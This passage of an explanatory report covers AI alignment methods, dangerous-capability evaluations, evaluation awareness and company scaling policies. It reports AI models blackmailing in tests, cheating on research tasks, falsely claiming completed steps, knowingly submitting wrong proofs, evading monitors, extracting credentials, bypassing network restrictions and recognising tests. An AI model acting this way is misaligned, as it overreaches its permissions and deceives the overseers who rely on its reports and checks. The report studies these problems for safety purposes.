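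Training can improve a model's score on a test without improving its conduct elsewhere. Anthropic found that training on dilemmas similar to the test reduced misconduct in the test but not in separate automated audits. It considers such training risky because it makes the test less able to detect remaining problems. For example, in a passage reposted by MarketNews, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on artificial test situations. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training.

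Training that looked less like the test generalized better. One set of examples, in which the model gave advice on difficult ethical questions, did so with 28 times less data. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, the text that sets out its intended values and character. Misconduct in the test fell by more than a factor of three, although the documents had nothing to do with blackmail or replacement.

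OpenAI's experiment with 230,000 fictional documents was less encouraging, since stories of well-behaved AI systems made little difference on realistic tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic used different documents, models and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Anthropic's experiment with cheese preferences suggests that documents may need examples alongside them. Models that only read documents explaining the preferences, without training on the preferences themselves, generalized less well to new subjects such as art and transportation.

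A model also has to recognise that a principle applies. A principle against attacking real systems offers little protection if a model persuades itself that its targets are simulated, as Claude models did in the misconfigured cyber exercises. Anthropic's audits had missed that problem, so good results in similar audits are only moderate evidence that principles will hold in unfamiliar situations.

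### Withholding a capability

Developers do not have to rely on a model's dispositions if the model lacks the dangerous ability. They can remove text on a subject before pre-training (data filtering) or try to erase the knowledge afterwards (unlearning).

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. They kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, and more than 90 per cent of documents met this test. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was about the dangerous subject. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training the model.

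The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. They tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the version where a model can't compare the listed options, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, but they matched an unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

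The researchers also tried to reverse the filtering by training the models further on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps, but the models still resisted relearning it. Attackers had overcome earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, within a few hundred steps.

One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison. This training changes the internal activity that dangerous text produces in a model, while preserving the activity that harmless text produces. In simple tests, it hid the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly brought the knowledge back, even without biology text. Such methods seem to suppress access to knowledge that remains in the weights.

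Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied with a question, but circuit breaking partly does. The researchers gave each model 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breaking mostly did not. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood further training followed by questions with the answer supplied.

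O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think good data would be harder to get, since the texts and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. The study also covers only small models and multiple-choice questions, not the practical work of making a weapon.

Filtering and circuit breaking both require someone to identify the capability first. The word list used for filtering came from documents that experts had already collected on a known danger, and circuit breaking needs examples of what to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has not worked well for general tendencies such as abusive language, and models trained without harmful text have sometimes been easier to manipulate.

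Filtering training data would work even less well for an ability that a model builds from common skills. Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills apparently came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer who wanted to prevent them by filtering might have had to remove much of the code. Nobody knew in advance which documents mattered, and the skills may not have depended on any small set of them.

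A model that reasons well might also work out what the filter removed. The filtered models were still skilled enough to use dangerous information as soon as they got it. A more capable system could search for the information, infer it from related subjects left in the training data, or find it by experiment. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether a model could rederive missing knowledge, and their small models would have been unlikely to manage it. Filtering therefore seems more effective for facts that are hard to infer than for methods that a good reasoner could reinvent.

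### AI systems as alignment researchers

If no method lasts, developers could repeat the alignment work for every new model and have AI systems do most of it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a first attempt at this in April 2026, on the weak-to-strong problem. Claude agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap on small Qwen models, while two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent. But The Decoder reported that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the approach in production.

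In a larger study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
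| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
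| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

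fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

It then combined the fractions by taking their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve scores on every benchmark. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general skills.

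According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, they also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the result did not generalize.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents found something better than the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

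Anthropic says this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap, since an idea scored zero if any benchmark did not improve, and only the agents could see the problem and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general skills. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones.

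The researchers also had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 had optimized against that same audit, and it was only two points behind the model it trained on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The checkpoint had also already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which models can learn to cheat.

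The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method and hoping for a lucky score. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents made little effort to hide what they were doing. A model that tried to hide its cheating would be harder to catch.

AI agents that do alignment research could mislead a developer even if they are honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the difficult part of alignment research is deciding what the results imply about a model nobody can safely test under real conditions. People often judge such questions badly. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice.

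Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, also worry about errors in combining evidence. Suppose each of five tests would miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. All five would miss it about 0.03 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but may miss it 20 per cent of the time if they share a blind spot. Tests designed by copies of the same AI system are more likely to share blind spots than tests designed by different people. A developer who overlooked this could be very confident in a wrong conclusion, even if every individual result were correct.

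### Abilities nobody has thought of

Filtering and unlearning can't target an ability that nobody has thought to list. The automated researchers have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues write that the agents have nothing to optimize without a benchmark. They propose training a model to predict the failures of each new generation from the training and the failures of earlier ones. This might catch problems that develop gradually, but the model would have little evidence for predicting a failure unlike any before.

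Scalable oversight depends less on foresight, since a judge can consider whatever a model does. But the judge still has to see the action and understand why it matters. A new ability makes both harder and widens the gap in ability between the model and the judge, which Engels and colleagues found damaging to oversight.

Training a model on principles is the best candidate for a method that holds as abilities grow, because a principle can cover actions that its writers never imagined. The evidence so far is indirect, because researchers have mostly tested trained models in new situations rather than giving them new abilities and checking whether the principles still held.

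Models trained on filtered data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could take a model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, train it on general principles without any examples from biology, and then teach it the missing biology. If it refused to help with an attack more often than a model trained only on refusals in other fields, the principles would have extended to an ability the model gained later. The models O'Brien and colleagues released are probably too small for this test, so researchers would first have to train a larger one.

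## How undiscovered abilities are looked for

Developers mostly find out what a model can do by giving it tasks, which works well for confirming an ability but poorly for ruling one out.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

If a model completes a difficult task, it has the ability, unless it cheated or had already seen the answer. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it's also possible that the prompt was confusing, the model needed a tool or more time, or the scoring program rejected a correct answer. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do.

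Faults in test software can lower scores without anyone noticing. While evaluating Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), even if they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Claude Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores did not change its conclusions. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a simulation that involves an attack on industrial equipment. It had got stuck on ordinary computer systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks. A later checkpoint finished the simulation.

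The compute limits that evaluators set also hide some abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 per cent of its shorter cyber tasks were solved only when models had budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with fewer than 30 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount to a score, with no plateau.

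A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap also makes progress look slower than it is.

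More compute doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, which tests health advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used particularly generous settings, with up to 30 million tokens and 999 submitted answers per attempt. This is realistic only if a user could also check that many answers.

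The number of attempts can change a verdict too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so p, its chance of success on each attempt, was about 0.3. Suppose an evaluator flags a model if an attacker using it has at least an even chance of completing the attack. The evaluator would not flag this model if the attacker had one attempt, but would if the attacker had three, because the chance of at least one success rises from 30 to 66 per cent.

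Ten attempts are also too few to measure p accurately. If 3 out of 10 succeed, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 7 to 65 per cent.

| Attempts allowed | If p = 0.07 | If p = 0.30 | If p = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 30% | 65% |
| 3 | 20% | 66% | 96% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 52% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Even ten failures would not have shown that the model was incapable of the attack, because a model that succeeds on 26 per cent of attempts will fail ten in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

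The formula applies to repeated attempts at one task and can mislead if p is an average over many tasks. A model that scores 30 per cent on 100 tasks may have a 30 per cent chance on each, in which case more attempts help a great deal. But more attempts don't help if it solves the same 30 tasks every time and never solves the other 70. Evaluators need the results for individual tasks to distinguish these cases.

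### The steps of a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to a particular serious harm. It begins with a threat model, a description of how the harm would come about. In one of Anthropic's threat models, AI systems speed up AI development, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further, until progress becomes dangerously fast. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked whether the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

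Nobody can directly test whether a model has the dangerous ability to automate research, so evaluators choose smaller tasks that a model with that ability should be able to do. Anthropic's tasks included making a low-level program run faster, speeding up the training of a language model and writing a compiler. A model that failed them would probably lack skills needed to automate research.

Evaluators try to get the best performance they can from the model. When asked to speed up a program, Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. In its biology tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a version without safety training, so that refusals would not hide the model's abilities. Anthropic gave the model search tools, studied its failures to improve the prompts, and reported the highest score from any version of the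 model.

A human baseline gives the score a practical meaning. Anthropic treats a 200-times speedup as equivalent to 8 hours of human work and a 300-times speedup as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 fell short of the 8-hour mark with one scaffold and passed the 40-hour mark with the other. Baselines also contain errors, since some experts are faster than others. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

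Some evaluations measure how much a model helps people rather than what it can do alone. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model's help, and experts judge the results. Anthropic ran such trials with biologists and compared the model's contribution with what people could have achieved using 2023 tools.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, so evaluators need to leave a safety margin by acting before the score reaches the level they fear. The margin has to cover what better elicitation might add and how much the model might improve before the next test. It may need to be large, since the task length measured in AISI's cyber tests rose sevenfold with a larger budget. An evaluator who tests with the smaller budget and fears 14-hour attacks should therefore act when the measured length reaches 2 hours, or 1 hour if that length might double before the next test.

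Finally, people have to judge what the evidence means. Mythos Preview did so well on the research tasks that the tasks could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not automate its research, mainly because staff had used it every day and found clear weaknesses. For example, after speeding up a program, a model ran about 160 more experiments, many with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

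The final decision belonged to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic says it is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model. The conclusion may well be right, but an outsider would find it much harder to check than a test score.

### The search for abilities nobody has named

An evaluation that begins with a threat model can only cover dangers that someone has imagined. Red teaming is more open-ended. Testers try to get a model to do something harmful or surprising, and they can follow up on whatever they find.

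Anthropic had a small group test an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving most staff access to it as an agent. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and it refused even under pressure. The tests also showed that it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for difficult mathematics problems.

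AI systems can do some of the searching. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator model runs about 2,300 sessions with the model under test, based on about 1,150 written scenarios, and a third model grades the behaviour. When Mythos Preview served as its own investigator, it found concerning behaviour more effectively than Opus 4.6 did, and in more realistic scenarios. An audit that uses a weaker investigator may therefore miss problems, and a developer testing its most capable model has no stronger one to use.

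Audits mostly look for bad behaviour. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, searched for abilities. They had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject", in a repeated cycle:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the tasks found so far, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new kind of task and writes a program that sets and scores examples of it. It adjusts the difficulty if the subject finds them too easy.
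3. It compares the proposal with the most similar existing tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a weakness if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Each task cost about ten cents. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle in a version the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. At the end, about 20 per cent of new proposals still passed the novelty check, so the search was far from covering everything the model could do.

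Human reviewers considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o also graded answers to tasks that had no single correct answer. The automatic grades agreed well with human ones overall, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. This score combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the grader accepted. Agreement was lower on the most difficult tasks, and the grader was slightly too generous.

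That is a serious weakness for finding unexpected abilities, because they are most likely to appear on tasks at the limit of what models can do. The scientist can also miss an ability because it never proposes a task that would reveal it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the examples Lu and colleagues describe are short written exercises. Finding an ability to attack a network would require tasks that last for hours and a realistic network to attack.

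Real use provides more varied tasks than testers can invent. OpenAI learned from internal use how persistently its long-running model would try to get past barriers. The most serious problems with Mythos Preview also appeared in internal use, after the 24-hour review had missed them. In one session, the model needed credentials to finish a coding task and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Anthropic explains that its automated investigator did poorly at imitating very long sessions and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work.

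Some behaviour is also too rare to show up reliably in a short test. Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses in internal use, and clearly dishonest actions in less than 0.0002 per cent. Testers would need about 30,000 responses at the first rate, and 1.5 million at the second, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. Monitoring real use can supply that many responses, but by then the model could already do damage.

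Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity before and after a stage of training. A large change would suggest where to look, even if nobody had a test for the new ability. Anthropic used this approach to investigate reckless actions by early versions of Mythos Preview. Many of these behaviours were already present in the base model, while others became more common during post-training. The researchers traced some of them to training data that had rewarded them, but struggled to link the changes to more general mechanisms inside the model. The comparison helped explain behaviour that people had already noticed, but did not uncover a new ability.

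### Testing during training

A developer that tests a model only once it is finished has little time to act on what it finds. Anthropic therefore tests several checkpoints and considers both how scores change during training and their final values. For Mythos Preview, it ran automated biology tests on multiple checkpoints. Trials with human participants take longer, so it ran those on an earlier checkpoint and used the automated scores to argue that this checkpoint was comparable to the final model. That is a reasonable compromise, but AISI's results with two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show that a later version can do things an earlier one could not.

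Training also reveals abilities, because a model attempts a huge number of tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 summarize several hundred thousand records of these attempts and flag surprising behaviour, which researchers then reviewed. In about 0.05 per cent of all attempts, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and download information that would help with its task. It succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. In about 0.2 per cent, it gained more access to its computer than the task allowed. These attempts showed that the model could sometimes escape restrictions, although none of the tasks was a test of that ability.

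Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Researchers picked out features related to concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged records in which one of these was unusually active. In one flagged record, the model could not complete a web browser task with the tools available. It opened the computer's application finder and used that to run commands, while a feature related to bypassing security was active.

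This kind of monitoring detects behaviour as it happens. Detecting a skill before it works would be more useful. Researchers have done this for modular addition and induction heads, but so far only in small models where they already understand the mechanism. Anthropic reports using checkpoint tests, reviews of training records and feature monitoring on its largest models, but the features it monitors mostly correspond to concepts its researchers chose in advance.

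### When tests become too easy

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. When Mythos Preview was announced, no public test of exploit development was hard enough for it, so Cheng and colleagues had it look for unknown flaws in real software and try to exploit them. This showed that the model was very capable, but did not measure its ability precisely enough to compare it with other models.

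Item response theory, a statistical method that places test questions and test-takers on a common scale, explains why easy questions are of little use. In its simplest form, the information that a question provides about a model's ability is

p(1 − p),

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question that the model gets right half the time provides 0.25 units. One that it gets right 98 per cent of the time provides only about 0.02, so a test would need nearly 13 times as many such questions to be equally precise. Anthropic uses this method to combine its benchmarks into an index of general capability. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score on the index more uncertain.

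Evaluators can make an old test harder by restricting the model, as AISI does with its token limit on shorter cyber tasks. The same limit makes models comparable over time. Evaluators can also build harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but building them takes expert work.

Failing an easy test can be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but passing one does not show that it has the ability. Once a test is saturated, meaning every new model passes it, the developer can no longer use it as evidence that a model is safe and still has no clear evidence that the model is dangerous.

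### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, weakens the evidence from tests of how a model behaves. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use.

A model's output doesn't always show whether it suspects a test, so Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos Preview's internal activity. Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to describe this activity in words, then checked the descriptions for references to tests. The model showed signs of unstated awareness in about 29 per cent of the conversations in the automated audit. Of the individual responses, 7.6 per cent showed awareness, stated or unstated, and another 9.4 per cent were unclear. Of about 2,700 responses from real internal coding work, roughly 0.3 per cent showed awareness.

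The low figure for real work suggests that the method was detecting something about the tests, although ordinary coding also involves fewer dramatic situations than an audit. The exact rates are less certain because the descriptions can contain invented details, and a second method of detecting awareness agreed with them only weakly.

A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose that a model recognizes a share r of tests, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at its normal rate in the rest. Then

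normal rate of misconduct = measured rate / (1 − r).

The normal rate is 1.4 times the measured rate if r is 0.29, and ten times if r is 0.9. The correction could be larger if the model mostly recognized the tests of the most serious misconduct. Mythos Preview was especially likely to recognize scenarios as tests when they involved resisting shutdown or having a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on others.

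Anthropic also measured the effect directly by suppressing the internal activity associated with awareness in an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help people with harmful requests. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Even with suppression, the model behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without it. This model's test results therefore seem to have been somewhat too favourable because of awareness, but still informative.

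It is less clear whether the problem grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness rises with size according to a power law. The study left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen models and found no simple rule that held across families. It reports that in two families, the signal of evaluation awareness was clearest in the late layers of small models and the early layers of larger ones.

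How models recognize tests may also change as they get larger. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models relied on the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. They removed telltale features from prompts and counteracted the models' internal signals of awareness. Together, these steps changed the models' behaviour in about 71 per cent of cases on average, more than either did alone. If the pattern holds for larger models, the whole situation a test presents will have to be believable, not just the prompt's format.

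All three studies used open models much weaker than today's leading systems. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also had significant rates of awareness that it did not always express. The model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Anthropic measured awareness differently from the three studies, so its figures can't be used to extend their curves.

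A model that recognized a capability test could deliberately score below its true ability. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable check, since Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

One response is to make tests more like real work. Anthropic's investigator can now connect the model under test to real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code. It can also continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview behaved badly. These sessions are realistic, but they are weighted towards problems people have already found. Anthropic acknowledges that a new model could appear safer while behaving just as badly in other situations.

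## Rules for models whose abilities are uncertain

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and to whom, before anyone knows everything it can do. Since 2023, the leading companies have handled this with if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and promises to have certain safeguards in place before continuing work on a model that reaches it. This lets the company put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them. It also lets people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does.

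### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such a model, Anthropic promises classifiers that screen requests and answers, controls on who may use the model without those classifiers, continual attempts to break its own safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. The company has to test its models and judge whether any has reached the threshold.

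The safety margin that a company needs depends partly on how often it tests. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models can complete grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t/4.7),

which is about 1.6 over three months and 2.4 over six. A company that tests every three months would have to act when a model reached about 64 per cent of the dangerous level. If it tested every six months, it would have to act at about 41 per cent. It would need a further margin for abilities that the tests failed to bring out.

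Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months and a sixfold margin in scale. A year later, Anthropic reported that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin because it could not confidently predict abilities that far ahead with its methods. It thought this posed little risk at the time, since capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

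Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, so developers sometimes apply safeguards when they can't rule the ability out. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This rule becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

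### Three company frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels of danger, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, because the model could do harm before release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

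Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its tests have lower "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities named | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; early work on misalignment |
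| When the company repeats its assessment | Every 3 to 6 months, and when a significantly more capable model appears | Before deploying a new frontier model, and after unexpectedly large improvements | Regularly, with no fixed interval |
| Safety margin | No fixed size, but an expected acceleration of AI progress can count | No fixed size | Alert thresholds below the dangerous level |
| A danger not on the list | Reports explain how the company chose its risks, and it may pause for any reason | A list of further risks to study, and criteria for adding to the main list | Periodic revision of the framework |

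Anthropic's first policy fixed its margin as a number, but none of the three companies does so now. Google DeepMind no longer fixes its testing interval either. In 2024 it aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. This approach suits abilities that nobody can measure well, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company kept its word.

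A company's choice of which abilities to list matters a great deal. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills. OpenAI had such a threshold, and in 2025 a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical level sounded extremely high. About 16 months later, OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models had reached that level.

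OpenAI adds a risk to its main list only if it meets five criteria, which C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* summarizes as plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. An ability nobody can yet measure would fail the second criterion. OpenAI took persuasion off the list in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to deal with political persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that society's need to respond to persuasive AI did not relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is related to persuasion, and for loss of control. Both are on the European Union's list of risks.

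### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had made this promise in 2023 regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped the promise in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026.

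Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. It argued that if one company paused to build safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own.

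Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause at any other time.

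In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and that this makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He credits the company for admitting the change in advance. The new policy adds duties, including regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments. The goals can still be useful. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company, by its own judgement, met one nearly three months early by building an automated system to search for ways around its safeguards against biological misuse.

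The new policy soon faced a test. A doubling in the speed of AI progress, meaning two years' progress in one, can meet the policy's threshold for automated research if automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple every year. Their combined growth is ninefold in a normal year, so a year at double speed would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in November 2026 show how hard it was to judge whether the AI self-improvement threshold had been met. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company said early in the month that it might soon reach the threshold. It admitted that it had not always recognized past accelerations promptly. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.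 Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, included an uncertain assessment that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The low end of that range is well below the doubling that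 the policy requires. Models can therefore cross a threshold based on the speed of progress months before anyone has enough data to be sure.

### What companies held back in 2026

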